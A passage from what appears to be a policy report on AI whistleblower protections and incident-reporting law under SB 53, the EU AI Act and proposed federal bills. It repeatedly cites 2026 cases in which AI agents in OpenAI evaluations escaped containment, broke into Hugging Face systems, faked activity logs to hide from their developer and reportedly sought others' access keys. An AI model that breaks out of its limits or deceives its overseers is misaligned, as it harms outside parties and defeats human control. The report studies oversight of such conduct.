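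Not disclosing incidents also carries legal risks, as California's lawsuit against OpenAI shows. A compiler can reduce the disadvantage to developers that disclose incidents by asking every developer the same questions and recording "no information" instead of zero incidents for those that don't answer. METR's study came close to this because four competitors agreed to similar access at the same time. But each company could approve what METR published from its confidential evidence, so readers still can't compare the four on equal terms.

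## Employees who report dangerous work

A company's employees often see transcripts or know how many runs it has carried out, while outsiders who compile incidents rarely do. In the United States, employees may also be the only people who would disclose a model's dangerous behaviour. CNA, a Singapore news channel, reported in September 2026 that no general US law requires developers to disclose such behaviour if it hasn't yet caused concrete harm.

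Employees have played little visible part in exposing the hazardous runs of 2026. Hugging Face caught the July attack, volunteers found the wiki posts and the RubyGems packages, and developers found most of the other cases in their own transcripts. No public record shows an employee reporting any of these runs to a regulator, but such reports are usually confidential.

### The steps from a concern to the public

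On 27 June, on-call staff at OpenAI let ExploitGym continue after a genuine alert. An engineer who disagreed with that decision would have had two weeks to raise the concern before the break-in at Hugging Face.

She could have started with her manager or an internal channel. SB 53, California's law on the most advanced models, requires large developers to offer an anonymous reporting channel. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff, quotes the law's requirement that the company update the person who reported every month on its investigation. Monthly updates would have been too slow here, and anonymity offers little protection when only a handful of people saw the alert.

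If her managers did nothing, she could have gone to the board, which can overrule them but depends on them for most of what it knows about technical work. Outside the company, she could have told California's attorney general. The EU's AI Office also has an online tool for such reports. A regulator can demand records, though it may take months to act. Legislators can hold hearings, and a journalist can publish within days but can't compel a company to hand over anything.

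An employee who reports dangerous work might lose her job at each step, and with it shares worth more than her salary. A foreign employee might also lose the right to stay in the country. SB 53 does not list journalists among the people to whom employees may safely report, so employees who go to the press often rely on anonymity. Some of the unnamed sources who told Reuters in July that OpenAI had been slow to notice its agents' attack may have been employees. Peter Buxtun, who exposed the Tuskegee study, went to a reporter only after his superiors had dismissed his letters.

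### Protections now in force

An employee's protection depends on where she works, what she reports and whom she tells. The table compares three laws in force with the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Congress has not passed.

| Law | Who | What they may report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Employees in California who assess or manage risk at a frontier developer | Specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk; violations of SB 53's safety rules | State attorney general, federal authorities, managers, certain colleagues |
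| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | All employees in California | Violations of federal, state or local law | Government agencies, public inquiries, managers, colleagues who can investigate |
| EU Whistleblowing Directive | People whose work contracts fall under EU law | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | The company, authorities and, in limited cases, the public |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (pending) | Current and former employees and contractors of AI companies | Security lapses, violations of federal law, and some dangers that break no law | The company, regulators, law enforcement, Congress |

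SB 53 sets a high bar for reports of danger. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that a risk counts as catastrophic only if it could cause more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. The engineer would have struggled to argue that agents with an improvised message board posed a risk of that size. SB 53 also covers only employees responsible for risk, so a colleague who trained the model and read the same transcripts might have had no protection.

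Section 1102.5 is older and covers everyone. It also bars company policies that stop employees from reporting violations, as the Institute for Law & AI pointed out to the state's AI advisers in its *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025). But the engineer would have needed reasonable cause to believe that OpenAI was breaking a law. A large developer that violates its own published safety framework violates SB 53, but OpenAI's framework may not have covered the research model in ExploitGym. If she thought the evaluation was dangerous but legal, section 1102.5 would not have protected her.

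Federal law has the same gap. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 covers reports of a "substantial and specific danger" even if nobody has broken a law, but only when government employees make them. Protections for private-sector workers mostly cover particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as defrauding shareholders. Sayidali and colleagues single out New York as an exception among the states because it protects more than reports of illegal conduct.

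According to Kodama and Chen's timetable, the EU directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It gives little protection to a researcher in San Francisco with an American contract. Meta declined to sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, but OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed it, promising not to retaliate against people who tell the authorities about systemic risks.

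### OpenAI's exit agreements

A *non-disparagement agreement* is a promise not to criticise someone, and employers often ask for one when an employee leaves. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, left OpenAI and refused to sign a lifelong one, although he believed this would cost him nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned. Journalists then reported the terms, and OpenAI dropped them. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the company had never taken back such shares from anyone. The threat of losing them could still have kept people quiet, and those who signed could not easily warn others about it.

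That June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They objected to broad confidentiality agreements and argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were insufficient because many of the risks they worried about "are not yet regulated". They also asked for a way to raise concerns anonymously with company boards, regulators and an independent organisation. The letter provided evidence about the obstacles to speaking but described no particular hazardous experiment.

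SB 53 later met some of these demands. A developer can't use a contract to stop a covered employee from making a protected report. But the law does not rule out a contract that stops the same employee from criticising the company in a newspaper.

### The federal bill

The dispute over the exit agreements helped persuade legislators to act, according to the Institute for Law & AI. On 15 May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) with two other Republicans and three Democrats. It would protect employees who reasonably believe what they report, even if they turn out to be wrong. An employee who suffered retaliation would complain to the Labor Department and could seek a jury trial in federal court after 180 days, according to the National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. Employees who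 won would receive reinstatement, double back pay and damages. Companies could not use confidentiality or arbitration agreements to avoid the law.

The most detailed criticism of the bill comes from its supporters. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis* (Gitau, Sayidali et al., 2026) points out that the bill covers a danger only if the company has failed to "appropriately respond" to it. The employee would have to prove both the danger and the inadequate response, which no comparable federal law requires. In early July, OpenAI could have replied that it had investigated the alert, rebuilt the damaged server and tightened some controls. Before speaking up, an employee would have had to guess whether a judge would consider that enough.

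The bill also leaves out many outside evaluators. A researcher at an evaluation organisation who discovers that a developer has misreported her results may have no protection if the developer retaliates by cutting off her access, because she is not its employee or contractor. Gitau and colleagues would extend the bill to anyone with access to a non-public model under a written agreement. They would also have it explicitly mention shares and immigration status, because it is uncertain whether a court would treat the loss of unvested shares as retaliation.

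Congress has had several chances to pass the bill. In June 2025, 22 organisations urged the responsible Senate committee to act on it. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. A House draft released the same month, the Great American AI Act, also protected whistleblowers. Its authors split it into separate bills, none of which had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

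In late September Grassley tried to pass his bill by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that a single senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and Grassley will have to introduce it again. Democrats, who take control of both houses that month, plan to examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Their hearings could give employees somewhere to take a concern even without a new law.

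A Utah House committee approved without dissent a bill that would have let whistleblowers at large AI developers sue. The bill died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

### Departures and disputes in 2026

In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about children's safety. Sayidali and colleagues present the firing as part of a pattern of silencing employees. OpenAI said the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. The timing is consistent with retaliation but doesn't prove it.

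In June an engineer, Devin Kim, sued xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok. He claims that it fired him after he repeatedly raised concerns about safety, discriminatory bias and other risks, according to Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*. He says in the suit that his attempts to put guardrails on Grok's development made him a target for the company's leaders. These are allegations, but a lawsuit, unlike a resignation letter, can force a company to hand over emails and test records.

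Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, had far more public influence. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports that he said he left partly because the people building AI sincerely think it could wipe out humanity this decade. Senators soon discussed a law that would require developers to show that they take reasonable precautions. Several industry leaders backed a slowdown, which CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* links to an Anthropic employee's warning.

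Coxon's forecast is useful evidence of what some researchers believe, but outsiders can't check it the way they could check a report that AI agents had entered a particular server on a particular night. Regulators need reports that can be checked, but these are more likely to reveal which employee made them, because only a few people could have described the server, while hundreds could have made the forecast.

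### Duties beyond the employer

Some professions protect members who report danger and also expect them to report it. Britain's General Medical Council tells doctors to act when they think patients are at risk, and it can take away their right to practise. The code of the US National Society of Professional Engineers requires an engineer to notify her employer and any other appropriate authority when a manager overrules her judgment in a way that endangers life. A state board can revoke an engineer's licence, but in most states many engineers who work in industry don't need one.

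Computing has similar principles but much weaker enforcement. The Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society, asks members to report signs of risk and says they may have to blow the whistle if their leaders don't act. It also warns that careless reports can do harm. The society can expel members, but people don't have to belong to it to train models. US licensing boards introduced an exam for software engineers in 2013 and dropped it in 2019, after only 81 people had taken it.

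A professional licence can strengthen an employee's position against her manager. If anyone qualified to replace her would have to report the same danger, the company gains little by firing her. But this works only if the profession recognises the danger. The doctors who ran the Tuskegee study were licensed, as were the many doctors who read about it, yet hardly any of them objected in the 40 years it ran.

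A duty to report "serious risks" would also be hard to apply. The on-call staff on 27 June apparently didn't think the run was dangerous enough to stop, so they would have had nothing to report. If the duty covered forecasts, everyone who shares Coxon's belief might have to report their employer. An anxious employee could protect herself by reporting everything, which would make urgent cases harder to find. Courts have interpreted the federal phrase "substantial and specific danger" for three decades, but not in cases about AI experiments.

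Specific reporting triggers would leave less to judgment. Staff might have to report if an agent reaches an outside system without permission, or if a company continues a run after confirming that an agent has breached its limits. The first trigger would have applied at OpenAI on 26 May, when a team noticed that agents in training had reached the internet.

Reports can leak dangerous or valuable information, and OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* notes that lawmakers must weigh disclosure against protecting trade secrets. Employees can reduce this risk by sending a short report to a regulator that can receive the evidence securely. But the public then depends on the regulator, so Gitau and colleagues would protect employees who go public when other channels have failed or serious danger is imminent. Some leaks would still happen, and companies make them more likely when they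 ignore internal reports.

The strongest objection to a professional duty to report is that employers may retaliate even where the law forbids it. Congress passed protections for people who report corporate fraud in 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed. Gitau and colleagues write that by 2010 the Labor Department had read the law so narrowly that more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases were dismissed, many of them because the employee worked for a subsidiary. Congress closed that gap eight years after passing the law. If protections failed in this way, a professional duty would leave people worse off, because they could lose their licence for staying silent and their job for reporting.

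Legal protection for employees who report dangerous work should come before any duty to report, and it should cover work that is dangerous but legal. A duty could then start with the few people whose job is to monitor hazardous runs. They see the evidence first, and a regulator could name them in advance without deciding who counts as an AI researcher.

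## When the law requires a report

A few governments now require AI developers to report certain incidents, although an employee who sees a dangerous run can usually choose whether to report it. In July 2025, only China and the EU had such a requirement for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. California, New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. These laws mostly cover harm that has already happened, so a developer that loses control of its agents may not have to report it.

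### California, New York and Illinois

California's legislature first passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, a narrower bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener. SB 53 covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10²⁶ calculations. It adds duties for "large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

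Every covered developer must report a *critical safety incident*. The law defines four kinds:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

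Under the law, a catastrophic risk must meet a threshold of more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage, and it must come from one of a few sources. Kodama and Chen list these sources as help with weapons of mass destruction, autonomous cyberattacks, serious crimes that a model commits on its own, and models that evade human control.

Only the fourth case makes an exception for evaluations. Deception doesn't count if it occurs in a test meant to elicit it, because otherwise a developer would have to file a report whenever such a test produced deception. The exception is narrower than Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, suggests when it describes the law as covering only incidents outside an evaluation.

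The developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. A large developer that fails to report, or that breaks its own published safety framework, faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation. The maximum fine is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold. Smaller developers must also report, but the penalty clause does not mention them.

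Large developers must also send the emergency-services office a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. Officials can learn from these summaries about risks from models that the public never sees. But the summaries are confidential, and because they cover forecast risks, they need not describe anything the company's AI agents have done.

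Legislators weakened several of these provisions shortly before the bill passed. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, they narrowed the definition of a critical safety incident so that some kinds of event count only if they result in harm, lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million, and dropped a requirement to publish risk assessments for internal models.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the beginning of 2027. Both shorten the reporting deadline to 72 hours but use "essentially the same definition" of an incident, according to Fischer and Presta. The shorter deadline therefore won't affect incidents outside that definition. RAISE also requires more detailed safety frameworks than California does.

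### The EU's rules

The EU AI Act's reporting duty applies to providers of *general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*. By default, these are models trained with at least 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes Article 55, which requires providers to "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" serious incidents and possible remedies. Providers report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, and where appropriate to national authorities.

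A *serious incident* is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many of these terms undefined or vague, which makes it hard for companies to decide what to report.

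The EU's Code of Practice turns "without undue delay" into fixed deadlines for the developers that signed it:

| Incident | Time to first report |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The developer must send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident. A final report is due within 60 days of the resolution and must explain the chain of events, the root cause and the corrective measures. The developer must keep its documentation for at least five years, so investigators should not find the gaps in the records that hampered the inquiry into America's radiation experiments.

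The Code sets a deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches, but they aren't in the Act's definition of a serious incident. The Commission counts them as serious incidents in its guidelines, which aren't binding. A company could therefore argue that the Act requires it to report a breach only if the breach also leads to one of the four listed results.

### The attack on Hugging Face under each definition

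The table compares the July attack with each definition. The last row is the category that appears in the Code but not in the Act.

| Definition | What happened | Reportable? |
|---|---|---|
| *SB 53*: tampering with or theft of weights, causing death or injury | No known injury or theft of weights | No |
| *SB 53*: harm from a catastrophic risk | Far below the threshold | No |
| *SB 53*: loss of control, causing death or injury | OpenAI lost control, but nobody was hurt | No |
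| *SB 53*: deception that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Agents faked some of their activity logs | Arguable |
| *AI Act*: death or serious harm to health | None known | No |
| *AI Act*: irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | None known | No |
| *AI Act*: breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights | Agents opened five customer datasets, apparently about hacking tests | Probably not |
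| *AI Act*: serious harm to property or the environment | Agents copied four private code repositories; Hugging Face had to repair its systems | Doubtful |
| *Code*: serious cybersecurity breach | Agents gained administrator-level access | Yes, if the guidelines are right |

On 10 August, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. He was clearly right about the first three kinds of incident, but the fourth is harder to judge. Agents hid their activity from the company that was supposed to control them. The exception for tests that elicit deception probably doesn't apply, because OpenAI built ExploitGym into an evaluation of hacking. Whether the agents' concealment showed a "materially" higher risk of catastrophe is open to dispute. Snow spoke 16 days before OpenAI and METR published their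 detailed reports.

The office later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That's a fair description of the law, but it doesn't settle whether this incident met the deception test. The late amendments probably mattered, because the attack would have been an obvious case if a loss of control counted without death or injury. Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered it.

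In the EU, the best argument under the Act itself is harm to property. Draft guidance for high-risk AI systems, a different category under the Act, lists as factors how significant the damaged property is and how permanent the damage is, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). By that standard, copying four repositories is a weak case because the originals survive. Hugging Face spent time and money repairing the systems, but it is unclear whether this amounts to "serious" harm.

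### Whether EU law reaches a test

An incident that meets the definition may still fall outside the AI Act if it happens during a test. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, though not testing in real-world conditions. Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the attack therefore probably fell outside the reporting rules.

But one of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on the market in Europe. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, a trade association, points out that OpenAI therefore has duties to secure it and report serious incidents. The argument is much weaker for the research model that OpenAI tested alongside it and never meant to release, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research before they reach the market. An identical attack by the research model alone might therefore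 have required no report. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, also considers the July attack reportable but warns that future incidents may not be.

The Commission takes a broader view. One of its officials, quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Four members of the European Parliament disagree, including Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act. They argue that current rules do "not apply to the research, testing or development phase", according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*.

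Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar in Brussels, told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that the Act is product legislation, built around the moment when a company places something on the market, but these agents reached real systems without anyone selling them. The Commission's reading fits the purpose of the law better, since an unreleased model can harm a victim as much as a released one. But it makes the duty to report depend on where the agents end up. Two developers could run the same badly contained test, and only the one whose agents happened to reach the EU market would have to report.

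### The Commission's inquiries

The AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models itself, and ask a provider to restrict a model, withdraw it from the EU market or recall it. The Commission can fine the provider up to 3 percent of its annual worldwide turnover. Providers of older models generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The office has about 125 staff, and Benifei says it needs more people and political backing.

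These powers suit a product on sale better than an experiment, because a developer can't withdraw a research model that was never on the market. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, also told Soares that a company can shut down one model and switch to another. He suggested that regulators consider restricting models' internet access until the developer has fixed the problem. That would have been more useful against the runs of May and July.

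OpenAI's first notice about Hugging Face was prompt. Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about their incidents before the public learned of them, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. So OpenAI must have notified them by 21 July, at most a day or so after it recognised the agents as its own and well within the Code's five-day limit.

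OpenAI's record on its other incidents is less clear. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* says that after researchers exposed the message board on the wiki in September, a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report about it but would not say when. But Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported on 18 September that the company had not reported the wiki. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* quotes Regnier as saying only that the Commission had received "an incident report" from OpenAI. The accounts may conflict because that phrase could also describe the earlier report on Hugging Face.

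If OpenAI did report the wiki, it may have gone further than the law required. In *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, Hennis (2026) compares the episode with the Act's definition of a serious incident and finds no death, no disruption of infrastructure and no obvious serious harm to property. He suggests that reading the definition narrowly would have fit poorly with OpenAI's promise that week to disclose more. The Code also makes reporting easier, because its signatories agree that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

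A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report on the RubyGems incident, although the AI Office knew of it and was in contact with the company. OpenAI said it could not confirm that its agents had tried to exploit security flaws on RubyGems. If they did not, the incident may not have been serious enough to report. But the case for a report is much stronger if agents tried to steal other users' access keys, as the researchers who examined the packages say. Under the Act, OpenAI makes the first decision about which account to believe, even though it has the most to lose from a report.

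In October the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their incidents. Its questions covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, citing Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), reported that the Commission considered the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient.

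The Commission had not formally opened an investigation, although several outlets reported that it had opened one. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that officials planned to start proceedings against both companies that month or possibly in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. It has not found that either company broke the law.

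Bloomberg's unnamed sources said the Commission could treat the incidents as failures to assess risk during internal research, so the case may not depend on the definition of a serious incident. Besides requiring incident reports, the Act requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the Commission told Soares that this duty runs from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. On that theory, OpenAI could be liable for letting the evaluation continue after the alert of 27 June, even if it had reported the attack perfectly. The Commission also asked whether the breaches had affected organisations in the EU, which matters for its argument that the Act applies.

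### Notice of large training runs

Regulators can also learn of a model before anything goes wrong if developers must announce large training runs. Article 52 of the AI Act requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the 10²⁵ threshold, or of learning that it will. The Commission can then ask questions during training.

The United States briefly had a similar duty. In October 2023, President Biden ordered companies to tell the federal government about current or planned training runs using more than 10²⁶ calculations, and to share the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. California's SB 53 does not replace it, since it does not require companies to give notice that a run is about to start.

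A notice of this kind gives a model's size, which is a poor guide to what its agents will be able to reach. It would not have described the ExploitGym evaluation, which ran after training. A developer might also argue that it does not have to notify the Commission of a research model it never intends to sell. Notification would still help officials, because they can't ask for a model's incident records unless they know the model exists.

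### What general law adds

General US laws also apply to AI companies, but most cover particular kinds of damage. CNA explains that under securities rules, a listed company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. OpenAI was not listed in July. Google's parent company is listed, but a break-in at three other companies would have to be very costly to matter to investors in a company that large.

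All 50 states require companies to notify people after a breach that exposes certain personal information, and federal law adds duties in industries such as health care and finance. These laws protect the people whose data leaked but do little for the owner of a server that an agent damaged. Most of the reported attacks by agents did not expose personal data. When an agent does reach such data, the duty to notify usually falls on the organisation that held it, which may not know whose agent was responsible.

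The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, can act against a company that misrepresents the safety of its products, for instance by concealing a known weakness. A developer faces less legal risk here if it makes no safety claims than if it makes false ones.

Computer-crime law punishes break-ins but does not require anyone to report them. Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prosecutors must prove that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, which is hard when no person chose the target. In The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face head Clément Delangue said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. Prosecutors could instead argue that a company recklessly or knowingly allowed the misconduct, according to CNA. That argument would be stronger if the run continued after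 an alert than if nobody knew it had gone wrong, which gives companies a reason not to record what they notice.

### Bills in Congress

Federal law has no general duty to report such incidents, but members of Congress introduced two relevant bills on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack. Buie-Moltz, in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance*, describes both:

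- The *FRONTIER Act*, by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would require incident reports, risk management and continuing assessments, along with independent audits.
- The *AI Kill Switch Act*, by Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, would require developers of certain powerful systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. Federal officials could intervene in an emergency.

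The second bill depends on something like the first, because officials can't use emergency powers over a run they haven't heard about. On 11 July, nobody in OpenAI's leadership understood that there was an emergency.

Another federal bill would require companies to report dangerous behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight. Its sponsor called it a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill", according to CNA. It would cover behaviour before anyone is hurt, which SB 53 mostly does not. Senators have also discussed a duty of care, under which the commerce secretary could ask developers for evidence that they take reasonable precautions. None of these proposals had become law by the end of November. Like the whistleblower bill, they will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

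### Whether more incidents should be reportable

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief published in September, argues that reporting laws should cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use, and near misses as well as actual harm. Its main evidence is that the public learned of the incidents of 2026 from independent researchers, victims, government evaluators and the developers' own announcements. Several jurisdictions already had reporting rules, but the public did not learn of the incidents through them.

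A wider definition would also make the deadlines more useful. None of the current laws clearly covered the warnings that OpenAI's staff saw in May and June. The table shows when a report would have been due under each law if it had covered those warnings, including the two state laws that are not yet in force.

| Deadline runs from | SB 53 (15 days) | Code of Practice (5 days) | New York and Illinois (72 hours) |
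|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May: agents in training reach the internet | 10 June | 31 May | 29 May |
| 27 June: staff trace an alert to ExploitGym | 12 July | 2 July | 30 June |
| 20 July: OpenAI recognises its agents in the attack | 4 August | 25 July | 23 July |

The agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July. If the deadlines ran from the June alert, California's 15 days would have ended a day after the break-in, and either of the shorter deadlines would have ended more than a week before it. If they ran from 20 July, every deadline would have fallen after the break-in. An official who received an early report might not have known whom to warn or had any power to stop the evaluation, but someone outside OpenAI could at least have asked why it was still running.

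The main practical objection is that regulators would receive too many reports. Agents often cheat and exceed their instructions, and a rule that covered every case would make the important ones hard to find. Suppose a developer runs 100,000 agents a week and one in 1,000 breaks some limit. The developer would file 100 reports a week, and an office of 125 people that supervises many developers could not read them properly.

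The number of reports depends heavily on what triggers one, though. Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 evaluation runs after the Hugging Face attack and found three incidents in which its models had entered other organisations' systems, or about one in 47,000 runs, according to Hardwareluxx. California's lawsuit alleges more than 80 incidents in which OpenAI lost control of agents. If they all fell within a year, OpenAI would have filed one or two reports a week, which a regulator could manage. A rule triggered by unauthorised access to an outsider's system would have covered the attack on Hugging Face and the Medicare breach without requiring an estimate of the chance of a catastrophe.

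Cost is a weaker objection, because a responsible developer has to find incidents whether or not it must report them. OpenAI has spent more than $500,000 a day on reviewing old tests, and most of that pays for finding incidents. Reporting adds the work of writing and checking a notice. This would burden small developers more, but California already reserves its heavier duties for large ones.

Timothy Laseter, who teaches operations strategy at the University of Virginia, told Buie-Moltz that the worst outcome would be companies hiding weaknesses because they fear that a report will automatically bring punishment or a shutdown. A deadline that runs from discovery can also reward a company for not looking, because the deadline never starts if nobody reads the transcripts and discovers an incident.

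A duty to monitor would reduce that second problem. Hennis notes that the Code of Practice already lists public forums and software repositories among the places a developer may watch for signs of its models. Watching these places could have led OpenAI to both the German wiki and RubyGems before outsiders found them, but the Code offers this as one of several methods and does not require it.

Laseter's colleague Chris Parker compares AI incidents with product recalls, where a manufacturer often knows of a defect that customers and regulators can't see. He argues that companies need a reason to come forward and must face credible consequences if they fail to act. For AI incidents, that would mean punishing a late or misleading report more severely than the incident itself. SB 53 does penalise a failure to report, but a large developer could easily pay $1 million to keep an embarrassing incident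 quiet.

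## Voluntary reports, near misses and legal protection

A *near miss* is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident but did not become one. A developer whose safeguards barely hold usually has no legal duty to report the near miss, so regulators and other developers hear of it only if someone volunteers the information. A future plaintiff may be able to use that disclosure as evidence.

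### Why near misses matter and why they stay hidden

Near misses are useful because they are more common than accidents. Suppose an agent in a test must get past two barriers to reach the internet. It gets past the first in one run in 1,000, and the second then stops it 49 times out of 50. The agent escapes about once in 50,000 runs, so a developer that investigates each near miss, where only the second barrier stopped the agent, has on average 49 chances to repair the first barrier before an escape.

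As Hoefer argues, a collection of reports can also show which controls fail repeatedly and which alarming behaviour rarely leads to harm. The reports are comparable only if they contain the same basic facts. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion piece, suggests recording the agent's assignment, the boundary it crossed, the evidence, how staff contained it and what effects it had.

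Organisations have several reasons not to report near misses. A near miss leaves no victim to complain, and a developer that reports one looks worse than a rival that says nothing. Managers can also take a near miss as proof that their safeguards work. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, NASA had repeatedly found damaged seals on its booster rockets, and managers came to accept the damage because earlier flights had returned safely.

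OpenAI has promised to report some of these events anyway. On 16 September it published six previously undisclosed cases, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*, and said that future incidents would not have to cause harm for the company to disclose them. In one case, from May, a model put a document on the internet and then cited it as a source. Even this harmless case took about four months to become public.

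### How pilots report their own mistakes

On 1 December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the crew that crashed.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, set up a reporting scheme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no such power, took over the collection of reports. The *Aviation Safety Reporting System* works like this:

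1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or member of the cabin crew sends NASA an account of what went wrong, with their name and contact details on a separate strip.
2. Analysts with aviation experience read the report and may call the person for more detail. If the hazard is urgent, they alert the FAA or others who can fix it, without saying who reported it.
3. NASA stamps the strip with the date and returns it as proof that the person reported. It removes names, employers and other identifying details from the account, and adds many of the reports to a public database.
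4. The FAA may not use the report to punish anyone. If it learns of the violation in another way, it can still put the violation on record, but it waives the fine or suspension if the person reported within ten days and meets certain other conditions.

The waiver does not cover deliberate violations, violations that show a lack of competence, or anyone the FAA has found in violation in the previous five years. Accidents and crimes are outside the scheme altogether, and NASA passes reports of them to the authorities with the reporter's name attached.

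People evidently trust the system, because they have sent NASA more than two million reports. It is harder to tell how many accidents those reports have prevented, since cockpit warning systems and training also improved over the same decades. Using US airlines' records from 1990 to 2007, Peter Madsen, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley (2015) found that airlines became safer after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after other near misses.

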